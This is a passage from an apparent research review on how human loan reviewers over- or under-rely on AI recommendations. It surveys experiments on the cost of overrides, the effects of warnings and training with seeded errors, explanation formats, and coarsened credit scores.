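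The experiments offer only indirect evidence about feedback. Dell'Acqua's recruiters received it on the 12 practice CVs but not on the other 32, and we can't tell what difference it made because every group received it. The advantage of recruiters with the weaker AI was almost the same in the first and second halves of the 32 CVs, so if they learned to work with it better, as they did according to the study's summary, they must have done so mostly during practice.

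### What it costs to disagree

The employer largely determines how much a reviewer benefits from catching an error and how much of a burden checking is. A target of ten applications an hour makes each minute spent checking a greater burden. In the earlier illustration, where 10% of outputs were wrong, a check had a benefit of 5 and a burden of 3. If a queue of customers doubles the burden to 6, it outweighs the benefit.

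A long override form can discourage reviewers from checking outputs as well as from overriding them. Reviewers fill it in only after finding an error, but the prospect of that extra work makes checking less worthwhile. If the form reduces the value of catching an error from 100 to 50, the average check is worth 2.5 to the reviewer. That is less than the 3 needed to justify it, so the reviewer is better off not checking.

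Requiring extra paperwork for overrides encourages deference more than requiring the same paperwork for every decision. If reviewers must write the same note whether they follow the software or override it, following it doesn't save them any writing. The loan officers at the Chinese lender wrote notes explaining their decisions and still approved thousands of loans that the AI had recommended rejecting.

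The effect of blame is harder to analyse because it doesn't always encourage reviewers to follow the software. Suppose an adviser sees a red light but has evidence that the applicant's true risk of default is only 4%. Approving the loan would be right for the bank, but the adviser would get a little credit in the 96% of cases where the borrower repays and a lot of blame in the other 4%. Rejecting the applicant carries no such risk. The adviser can expect to lose by approving the loan if the blame is more than 24 times as heavy as the credit, which is quite possible when nobody praises staff for ordinary loans that go well.

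An adviser who approves an applicant after a green light can say that anyone would have done the same. But rejecting the applicant is also safe for the adviser, unless the bank penalises lost business. We should therefore expect fear of blame to make advisers defer more to wrong red lights than to wrong green ones, and to reject some good applicants needlessly.

Interviews support parts of this reasoning. Züger and colleagues report that staff who fear serious consequences from a wrong decision may examine a case for longer but be less willing to override the recommendation. They also ask whether a bank discusses the system's weaknesses openly or discourages criticism of it. If criticism is unwelcome, an adviser who finds an error is unlikely to report it, and colleagues will then keep accepting the same error.

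The interviews point to several other influences:

- **Pay and promotion.** Reviewers may be more cautious if their bonus depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on how much they lend.
- **Beliefs about the system.** Some people who worked directly in lending greatly overestimated what the software could do, which may lead them to trust it too much.
- **Beliefs about the job.** Most of those interviewed saw human expertise as central and superior, but others considered the software's recommendations more objective.
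- **Escalation.** Staff's trust also depends on whether the system passes doubtful cases to a person. Advisers who know that unclear cases get a yellow light may assume that every green or red light is safe.

These interviews show what people in and around German lending believe influences reviewers, but they didn't measure how much each factor changed decisions. Time targets and override paperwork aren't on the list of factors. The argument that they matter in lending rests on the effort of checking and on research in other fields, such as Romeo and Conti's finding that people defer more under time pressure. The call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory investigation, but no one compared them with workers who could drop it freely. Experiments have measured how people's effort changes with the AI's accuracy and how multitasking affects their attention.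 Blame plausibly affects overrides, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

### Overconfident reviewers who still check less

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave an AI too little weight, even though they made less effort when it was confident. All the causes above would lead us to expect reviewers to give it too much weight.

In the first part of the experiment, 1,501 people recruited online each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw the probability that each statement was true, calculated from GPT-4o's answers, and could search the web before deciding. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20. After each statement, they saw the right answer.

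Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but how they compared with the AI varied greatly with the probability it gave. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, well above the 50% they could have achieved by following it. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had accepted its answer. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

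Both findings can hold because effort determines how much evidence people collect, while confidence determines how much weight they give it. Someone can glance at one search result and trust it as much as an hour of research. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. This overconfidence was especially strong among people who said they had used no outside source.

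Agarwal and colleagues estimated that removing overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible gain of 2.2 from combining the evidence perfectly. Correcting how people weighted the AI would add only 0.1 points. The loss from reduced effort was also modest. When the AI was confident that a statement was false, participants' own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 points less often than without an AI assessment, but this changed little for other statements. Unlike Dell'Acqua, they found no sign that people would decide better with less precise information.

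This combination can produce errors in both directions. A reviewer who looks only briefly at a confident output will often miss the evidence against it and accept a mistake. A reviewer who does notice something odd may give it too much weight and override a correct output. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% AI fit this pattern, since they spent no longer on each CV than people without an AI and still rejected much of its good advice.

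People can give an AI too little weight without being overconfident. The radiologists in the earlier experiment gave their own evidence about the right weight but discounted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues describe both groups with the same formula, in which the log odds of a person's final belief are a weighted sum of the log odds from the AI and from the person's own evidence. Both weights should be 1 if the two sources are independent and cases are equally likely to be true or false.

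Suppose the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 90%, while the person's own evidence alone would suggest 20%. The estimated weights for each group then give these results:

| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Final belief that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reviewer | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 35% |

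The ideal reviewer sides with the AI, but both groups override it. An observer could not tell from their decisions alone that the fact-checkers had overrated themselves and the radiologists had underrated the AI. Warning either group not to trust the AI would make their answers worse in this case.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Loan officers are professionals, but they get so little feedback that experience may do less to correct their confidence, so they don't fit clearly into either group.

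The same behaviour may do more harm as models improve. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues applied their results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Using the same method, they predict that people would slightly outperform the older model, but that people who saw GPT-5.6 Sol's assessments would get only 83.0% right. This assumes people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024, although someone who had worked with the stronger model for months might trust it more and check it less.

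## Does training reduce over-reliance, and which kind?

Training can reduce over-reliance, but the effect depends largely on what trainees do. They may read a warning, take a course on how AI works, practise with software that fails, or work through cases and then see the right answers. Practising with failures has the best evidence behind it, but it helped only with the type of failure that trainees had met. Only one of the experiments below included bank staff, and it did not test training. Few of the experiments measured whether trainees also began to reject correct outputs, although the lending studies found that problem to be at least as serious as over-reliance.

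### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Training can be as simple as a one-sentence warning on a screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and used the majority colour to decide whether a patient had a fictitious disease. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded the few who could not learn the rule.

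An AI then labelled 60 images as positive or negative while participants made their own decisions. It mislabelled ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more images without the AI.

Participants read the message once, before the first of the 60 images. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, both groups read that AI can help to reduce human error, and one group also read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

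The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every such error with the AI on meant following wrong advice. For the second experiment, the figures average the two versions of the task:

| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
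| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The encouraging results of the first two experiments are less firm than the averages suggest. In the first, the only clear difference between groups was that people told the AI was "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people told nothing, and only on the later images with the AI on. The gap between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could easily be due to chance. Vicente and Matute recommend telling users the error rate rather than the accuracy rate, which costs nothing and may help, but their data don't show that it works better.

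In the second experiment, the warning cut errors by almost half. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made the mistakes the AI suggested about eight times as often as people working without an AI. The task and the wording were the same in both experiments, so it is hard to say which result a bank should expect.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped in the third experiment once the AI was off, because the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the nine-point gap between them may be due to chance.

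The errors that remained after the AI was gone matter in lending too. An adviser who has seen the software give red lights to hundreds of applicants with gaps in their income may keep rejecting such applicants when it gives no clear answer. The most similar cases in the experiments were images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither answer was correct. In the first two experiments, the messages did not clearly change how often people classified these images in line with the AI's earlier mistakes.

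One result from the first experiment helps explain why a warning may achieve so little. At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. People who had read nothing about its accuracy came closest to the true figure of 17%, with an average guess of 22%, yet they had followed the most wrong advice. They knew roughly how many recommendations were wrong but hadn't worked out which ones. Similarly, a banker who reads that a score fails one time in twenty still doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

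The warnings didn't appear to make people reject correct advice. In all three experiments, people did so less than 2% of the time, with or without a warning. But they could confirm that the advice was correct by looking at the colours. A loan officer can't check a credit score so easily, so a warning might lead them to reject accurate ones.

A small increase in the number of correct outputs that reviewers reject would cancel the benefit. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 applications right, and a warning reduces the share of the 50 wrong outputs that reviewers follow from 30% to 17%, as in the second experiment. That prevents six or seven mistakes. If the warning also leads reviewers to reject an extra 0.7% of the 950 correct outputs, it causes just as many new ones. A trial would need thousands of decisions to detect such a small change.

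Earlier research also suggests that warning people about an AI's flaws may not stop them from following its bad advice, and can make them trust a good model less. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people learned about an AI's limitations and likely sources of error, and that they could contradict it, but still followed its wrong recommendations. In another, by Gaba and colleagues, people who read that a model might be biased trusted it less even when it was fair.

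The nearest evidence from banking comes from the European Commission experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, in which the discriminatory AI swayed the bankers and HR staff as a group despite a warning about it. Everyone who used that AI got the warning, so the experiment can't show what difference the warning made.

### Courses in AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, is the best-known test of whether people remain prone to automation bias after a training course. Its 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

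Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical sources. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
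|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the harm in the three with errors. If the doctors in the second group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they made the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones, compared with 90.5% for doctors given sound advice. Their 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from flawed advice.

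The trial can't show how much the course helped, because it had no untrained group. The course halved the loss on the reasoning score if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points instead of 14, but it had no effect on the loss if they would also have lost 14. To measure the effect, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give some doctors in each group flawed advice.

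Part of the 14-point difference could also have arisen because ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations helped the comparison group. The same caveat applies to the heart tracings and mammograms.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also lacks the untrained group needed to measure what the training adds, because all 60 licensed doctors in the trial had received AI training. There is some evidence that courses leave room for improvement. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 AI-trained doctors, those who also saw accuracy cues on the screen scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations.

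Research on students is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The two don't strictly conflict, because managing how one uses a tool is a broader skill than rejecting its wrong answers. A course might teach people when to consult an AI and how to question it, but still leave them unable to spot a plausible mistake.

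Bank reviewers have less use for some of that broader skill. The doctors in Pakistan could decide whether to ask ChatGPT at all, and the quality of their prompts matters in ordinary work. A loan officer doesn't write a prompt to get a credit score, and usually sees the score before reading the file. Prompting lessons may help staff who draft letters or summaries with a language model, but they would do little for someone checking a traffic-light rating.

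### Meeting the software's failures in practice

Trainees can also learn about errors by experiencing them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with telling trainees about errors. Engineering students learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check any of this themselves by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

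The researchers excluded one of the 24 students for not following the procedure. The others spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid in three 20-minute practice units. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and correctly detected and diagnosed all ten for the rest.

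To make sure students noticed the missed faults, the researchers had them write down every fault they found and gave them feedback after each unit. The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid worked perfectly for the first nine, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Told that the aid might fail | Told, and met two missed faults in practice |
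|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Students whose practice had included faults the aid missed made about a third more checks when it reported no problem, and far fewer of them overlooked the first missed fault. This reduction in omission errors was large for training that involved only two failures and some feedback, but its exact size is very uncertain because there were only 23 students.

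By the second missed fault, students who had only been told about failures had experienced one themselves, and they did almost as well as those who had practiced with failures. Spacecraft operators who overlook a leak find out quickly because the readings soon reach a dangerous range, but a bank that overlooks a forged payslip may find out a year later or never. Practice with failures is therefore likely to be more valuable in lending, where staff can't rely on discovering their mistakes on the job.

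The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms checked diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. On average, the students looked at 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis.

An earlier experiment from the same research group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. After practising with an aid that gave false diagnoses, trainees checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when no alarm was showing. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of a system separately, and that training should include failures of every function trainees will rely on.

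A bank adviser who practises on wrong red lights may learn to question recommendations but still assume that documents are genuine when the fraud software raises no flag. Advisers would therefore also need to practise on forged documents that the software has missed. If the bank also uses a language model to summarise files, staff would need to practise on summaries that state something false and on summaries that leave something out.

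The narrow effect also has an advantage, because trainees who had experienced missed alarms did not come to distrust everything the aid did. A bank could make staff more alert to one weakness in its software without much risk of discouraging them from using its other functions, although the researchers did not count how often trainees rejected correct diagnoses.

More checking would not have prevented every commission error. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had already been checking more thoroughly, looking at 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who were misled. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis false. They either didn't understand what they saw or didn't trust their own conclusion. A course that only told such people to open more documents would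 not help them.

These experiments seem to contradict the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Manzey co-authored both the review and the spacecraft experiments. The review is consistent with the experiments if "prevented" means removed altogether, because 18% of the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked one. Simple practice also differs from practice with failures, because someone who works for months with software that is nearly always right mostly practises accepting its outputs.

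### Being good at the job without the software

Staff who can do the work well alone may still accept wrong AI outputs. Experience and knowledge of the field protected people most consistently in Romeo and Conti's review, but both sets of training experiments show that skill can protect people much less than one might expect.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, all participants had passed the same practice test. Those working without the AI misclassified only 4% of the images that the AI got wrong, compared with about a third for those working with it. Bahner and colleagues' students had spent hours diagnosing faults by hand before using the automated aid, and about three-quarters still accepted its wrong diagnosis.

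A refresher course in credit analysis may therefore improve decisions on files that staff study, but do little for those they accept at a glance. It should help most with people like those in the spacecraft experiment who saw all the evidence and failed to use it. A new adviser who doesn't know what a severance payment means for a pension can't correct the red light even after reading the letter.

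### Practice with the right answers

*Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an online experiment that tested whether people use an algorithm better when they see the right answers. A credence good is something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. The 1,263 participants made estimates with the algorithm's help but could not tell how good its advice was.

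The researchers then tried two remedies. They explained to some participants how the algorithm worked, which helped them recognise that it was biased but made their decisions worse. They showed others the correct answer after every round, and their decisions improved.

The result for explanations should worry anyone planning a course made up of slides about how a model works. To correct for a bias, a reviewer must know that it exists, how large it is and which cases it affects. Someone who learns only that a valuation tool tends to overestimate may lower every estimate, including accurate ones, or lower them by too much.

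An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine gives a gloomier account of what appears to be the same experiment. It says that people do not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. That is accurate, but it omits that people improved when they saw the correct answers. They learned little from repetition alone, which is what most reviewers get at work.

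Feedback can improve people's decisions without improving their judgment of when to trust the software, because seeing the right answer after each estimate may simply make them better estimators. A bank would welcome that too, but the skill might not carry over to a different product. A sense of when the software fails might carry over, as long as the software stays the same.

Feedback didn't fully correct people's use of AI in experiments either. Agarwal and colleagues' participants remained overconfident despite seeing the right answers, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected much good advice after practising with feedback. Nobody had shown either group their own pattern of mistakes. A trainer could do this, for example by telling an adviser that 11 of the 14 outputs they rejected were correct, but whether that would work better is an open question.

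Some courses now combine teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a web-based chatbot. According to the paper, few empirical studies have evaluated automation bias at this stage of medical training.

### How long the effects last and how far they carry

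None of these trials retested trainees weeks or months later. The online experiments by Vicente and Matute took about 14 minutes, so the warning was never more than a few minutes old. Bahner and colleagues ran their 100-minute test on the same day as the practice with failures. These results show that a single message or exercise can influence the next hour or so of work, which is much easier than changing what an adviser does months after a course.

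The effect of training with failures may well fade. Such training probably works by raising a reviewer's estimate of how often outputs are wrong, and every correct output the reviewer then sees lowers that estimate again. The effect is therefore likely to fade sooner when the software is more accurate.

Whether these findings apply to lending is just as uncertain. The participants were students, doctors and people recruited online, and the tasks involved coloured cells, spacecraft faults, illnesses and estimates. In the coloured-cell and spacecraft tasks, anyone who looked at the evidence could be sure that a wrong output was wrong, but most evidence in a loan file only makes default more or less likely. None of the finance experiments in Romeo and Conti's review tested bank staff, so they don't settle the question.

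### What a course for reviewers should include

The evidence favours a practical exercise over a lecture. Trainees should work through realistic files with the software's actual outputs, including seeded errors, and decide each one as they would at their desks. A trainer can't rely on errors turning up by chance. If software is right 95% of the time and a trainee works through 40 ordinary files, there is a 13% chance that none of them contains an error. The errors should also cover each way the software can fail, since trainees in the spacecraft experiments became more careful only with the function that had failed them:

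- **A wrong recommendation to reject.** The software gives a red light to a couple whose pension will start in ten months, and a letter in the file confirms it.
- **A wrong recommendation to approve.** The software gives a green light based on an income that the applicant's bank statements contradict.
- **A missing flag.** The monthly figures on a payslip don't add up to the yearly total, and no warning appears.
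- **A misleading summary.** A language model's draft leaves out a guarantee that appears in the company's accounts.

Each error in the training files should leave evidence that a careful reviewer could have found at the time. The trainer should mark whether a decision fitted the evidence in the file, even if the file is an old loan with a known outcome. If a trainee rightly approves 25 files that each carry a 4% risk of default, on average one of those borrowers will default, and marking by repayment would teach the trainee that a sound decision was a mistake. Marking by evidence also allows the course to include wrongly rejected applicants, who never appear among old loans.

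Feedback should come soon after each decision and cover correct outputs as well as wrong ones. If the software is 95% accurate, a trainee who rejects one in ten correct outputs would wrongly reject nine or ten of every 100 outputs, when only five contain errors, even though the habit may look like healthy scepticism during the exercise.

Trainees also need to know that the exercise contains far more errors than their real work does. Suppose a fifth of the practice outputs are wrong, while the true rate is 2%. A reviewer notices that an employer's name differs slightly between two documents, which is five times as common in files with a wrong output as in files with a correct one. A reviewer who still assumes the practice rate would put the chance that this output is wrong at 56%, and overriding it would look sensible. At the true rate, the chance is about 9%, which justifies a phone call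 to the employer but not an override.

Warnings can support the exercise if they are specific. In their messages to participants, Vicente and Matute never identified which images the AI got wrong, although its errors always involved the same mix of colours. Nobody tested such a warning in these experiments, but it would give participants who guessed the error rate correctly the information they still lacked. A bank that knows its form has no field for severance payments can tell its advisers. They could then look closely at the few applicants affected, and would have no new reason to doubt the software's output for anyone else.

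A single training session is probably not enough, because a run of correct outputs could quickly undo it. Short refreshers with new errors seem a sensible precaution, though no trial here shows how often staff would need them. The refreshers would also have to change whenever the software does, because an adviser who has learned where the old version fails may look for the new version's mistakes in the wrong places.

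## Which changes to the screen and the workflow reduce over-reliance?

A bank can also change what reviewers see and what they must do before they decide. These changes apply to every file and don't depend on what staff remember from a course, but the evidence for them is mixed. Explanations helped microloan evaluators who also had fuller files, while extra detail made consumers worse at spotting some errors. A simpler score improved loan specialists' decisions, mainly because they stopped rejecting good advice. Making people decide before they see the output has reduced over-reliance in the laboratory, but a version of this made no clear difference to loan specialists.

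### What an explanation adds to a score

A feature-based explanation lists the inputs that moved a score and how far each one moved it. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the gap between an applicant's score and the average score among the inputs:

score = average score + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

Suppose the average applicant has a 5% risk of default and the software gives the man with the severance payment 30%. The explanation might show that a lack of income added 28 points and a long account history took off 3. An adviser who has read the pension letter can see that the 28 points come from a gap in the form, but one who hasn't may find the red light more convincing because the calculation looks tidy. The explanation shows what moved the score, but not whether the input was true or deserved that much weight.

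Explanations can reveal faults in an AI's recommendations that a score alone doesn't show. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it marked down non-White or female borrowers, even though its recommendation would have earned the most profit. In the microloan experiment by Wang and colleagues, seeing the algorithm's rationale made evaluators' overrides more accurate.

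Reviewers can test an explanation more easily when they have other evidence to compare it with. In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, loan decisions improved significantly when evaluators had both the machine's explanation and fuller information about the applicant. They noticed relationships in the data they would otherwise have missed, and they showed less gender bias.

Lu and Zhang credit this to active rethinking, in which the combination prompts people to reconsider their first impression of a case. If they are right, a bank that adds explanations to a screen but hides the bank statements would lose much of the benefit. Better decisions don't prove that over-reliance fell, because they could also come from evaluators rejecting fewer correct outputs.

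### Detail that made errors harder to spot

*Credit where credit is due*, an experiment by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) for the FCA, shows how much the type of error matters. The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five fictional credit applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant, read an algorithm's decision with an explanation, and either accepted or challenged it. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

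Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful rejections, each with a different cause:

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm's data showed a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed none.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** The algorithm rejected someone over debt collection accounts alone, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit.
- **Relevant facts ignored.** The algorithm never considered an income of £280,000.

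Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. Another showed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important they were and which way they pushed the decision. A third combined those factors with the sources and averages, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people spotted each error with the list of data, and how far the other groups differed from them in percentage points:

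| Error | List of all data | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

People who saw the rule accepted 41% of the decisions that relied too much on one factor, while those who saw the list accepted 23%. For the decision that ignored a high income, acceptance was 69% with the rule and 49% with the list. The detailed explanations had no offsetting benefit, because more than 90% of people in every group accepted the correct decisions.

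Belton and colleagues suggest that a description of the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether it followed the logic instead of whether the logic makes sense. In the German severance case, an adviser shown a rule such as "no current income, so reject" would find nothing wrong if they checked only whether the software followed it, because it did. The simple list may also have helped by putting the ignored income next to the average for past applicants, where it would stand out.

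Participants who saw the more detailed explanations felt better informed. They were 4 to 6 points more likely to say they were confident about challenging a wrong decision, and 16 to 18 points more likely to identify the factor that mattered most to the algorithm. So a bank that tested its explanations by asking staff whether they understood them would probably have chosen the wrong one.

Every group in the experiment saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The participants were consumers judging rejections from the applicant's side, whereas a bank adviser may have reasons to let a rejection stand. Only the wrong-data error was a plain contradiction. For the other two errors, the researchers defined the right answer with their own simplified model of missed payments, and a cautious lender might disagree with it.

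### Do explanations make people trust the AI too much?

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues argue that explanations can cause over-reliance by making an AI look competent and responsible for the outcome. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their mind. A random half also saw a feature-based explanation. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong.

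On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice left each person with about 0.4 fewer correct answers out of 12.

After the 12 cars, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how far it was responsible for the result. People who had seen explanations found the reasoning somewhat clearer. People who found it clearer also tended to rate the AI as more competent and more responsible, and those who gave higher ratings on either measure tended to switch from right to wrong more often. Among people who gave similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer switched from right to wrong less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that clarity itself helps people reject bad advice, but that the added trust and the shift of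 responsibility outweigh this benefit.

The randomised comparison gives weaker support than this account suggests. The paper's correlations imply that people given explanations switched from right to wrong about 0.3 more times on average than people without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The rest of the argument depends on ratings that people gave after the task. People who had often followed the AI's advice might have justified doing so by rating it competent, in which case their reliance produced the trust.

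Together, these experiments support showing reviewers the facts behind an output and enough of the file to check them. They give a bank little reason to also show the decision rule.

### How a vaguer score can improve decisions

Coarsening means showing a score as a broad category, such as above or below a threshold, instead of an exact number. The German traffic light does this, as do the automated underwriting systems of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which sort applications into categories such as "approve" and "refer". Coarsening may help real reviewers because they don't weigh the exact number correctly, though it could only hurt a perfectly rational reviewer because it removes information.

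Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, work out when this happens. Suppose a loan officer knows nothing about applicants that the AI doesn't know, and wrongly approving a loan costs the same as wrongly rejecting one. The best policy is to approve whenever the AI puts the chance of repayment above 50%. The officer might instead average the AI's figure with a personal estimate.

Now replace the exact figure with a message that the score is above or below 50%. Suppose scores above the line average 80% and scores below it average 25%, and the officer averages those values with the personal estimate:

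| AI's exact score | Officer's own estimate | With the exact score | With the message | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 47.5%, reject | 60%, approve | Approve |
| 45% | 70% | 57.5%, approve | 47.5%, reject | Reject |
| 95% | 10% | 52.5%, approve | 45%, reject | Approve |

The message corrects the first two decisions because it groups a marginal score with stronger ones on the same side of the cutoff. It makes the third one wrong, because only a very high score would have changed the officer's mind. Coarsening helps overall if close calls like the first two are more common than strong disagreements like the third.

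### Where to draw the line

The best line would differ from file to file, because it depends on the officer's own impression of each applicant. A bank doesn't know that impression in advance, so it needs one threshold for everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a good choice is usually the score at which someone who knew only the score would start to approve. Approving pays if the expected profit is larger than the expected loss, which gives

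threshold = loss from a default ÷ (loss from a default + profit from a repaid loan)

If the loss on a default equals the profit on a good loan, the threshold is a 50% chance of repayment. If one default wipes out the profit on ten good loans, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. A bank that copied the 50% threshold from an experiment would therefore label many loss-making loans as good.

Moving the line changes which applicants get a favourable message. It also changes which officers follow the message, since "above 70%" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50%" and will persuade more of the doubtful ones. A bank might therefore gain by moving the line away from the score-only threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the gain is small if a slight move changes few officers' willingness to follow the message, and if the cases in which officers follow it are similar to the rest. They think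 both conditions hold in many workplaces.

### Five screens for loan specialists

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. Each file showed the loan amount, the yearly repayment, the applicant's age, income and time in their job, and three credit scores. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time and paid the specialists 10 cents for each correct decision, so under the theory, the best threshold was 50%.

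After ten practice files, every specialist judged ten files with each of five screens, in random order. One showed no AI output, one showed the AI's exact probability of repayment, and three said only whether that probability was above or below a threshold:

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
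| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% threshold beat the exact probability by 4 percentage points and the application alone by 6. Adjusting for which loans each group saw reduces the advantage over the exact probability to about 3 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The other two thresholds did no better than having no AI, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the improvement. Specialists also averaged 42.6 seconds per file with the 50% threshold, about three seconds less than with the exact probability.

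Even with the best screen, they reached 74%. They would have reached 82% by always following the AI and 66% by approving every applicant.

This mostly reduced under-reliance. The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so departing from its advice was, on average, a mistake. When shown the exact probability, they gave their own impression too much weight. The 50% threshold helped mainly by leading them to approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have rejected, especially when they were unsure.

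Coarsening the AI's scores could do harm when reviewers have information of their own, because they need the exact score to judge how much evidence an override requires. Suppose two applicants each have a letter on file of a kind that is three times as common among people who repay as among people who don't. If the AI gives the first applicant a 45% chance of repayment and the second 10%, the letter raises the first to 71% but the second only to 25%. A reviewer who sees the exact scores can approve the first applicant and reject the second, but one who sees only "below 50%" for both can't tell them apart. Dreyfuss and Hoong have begun experiments in which people have information the AI doesn't, such as an interview.

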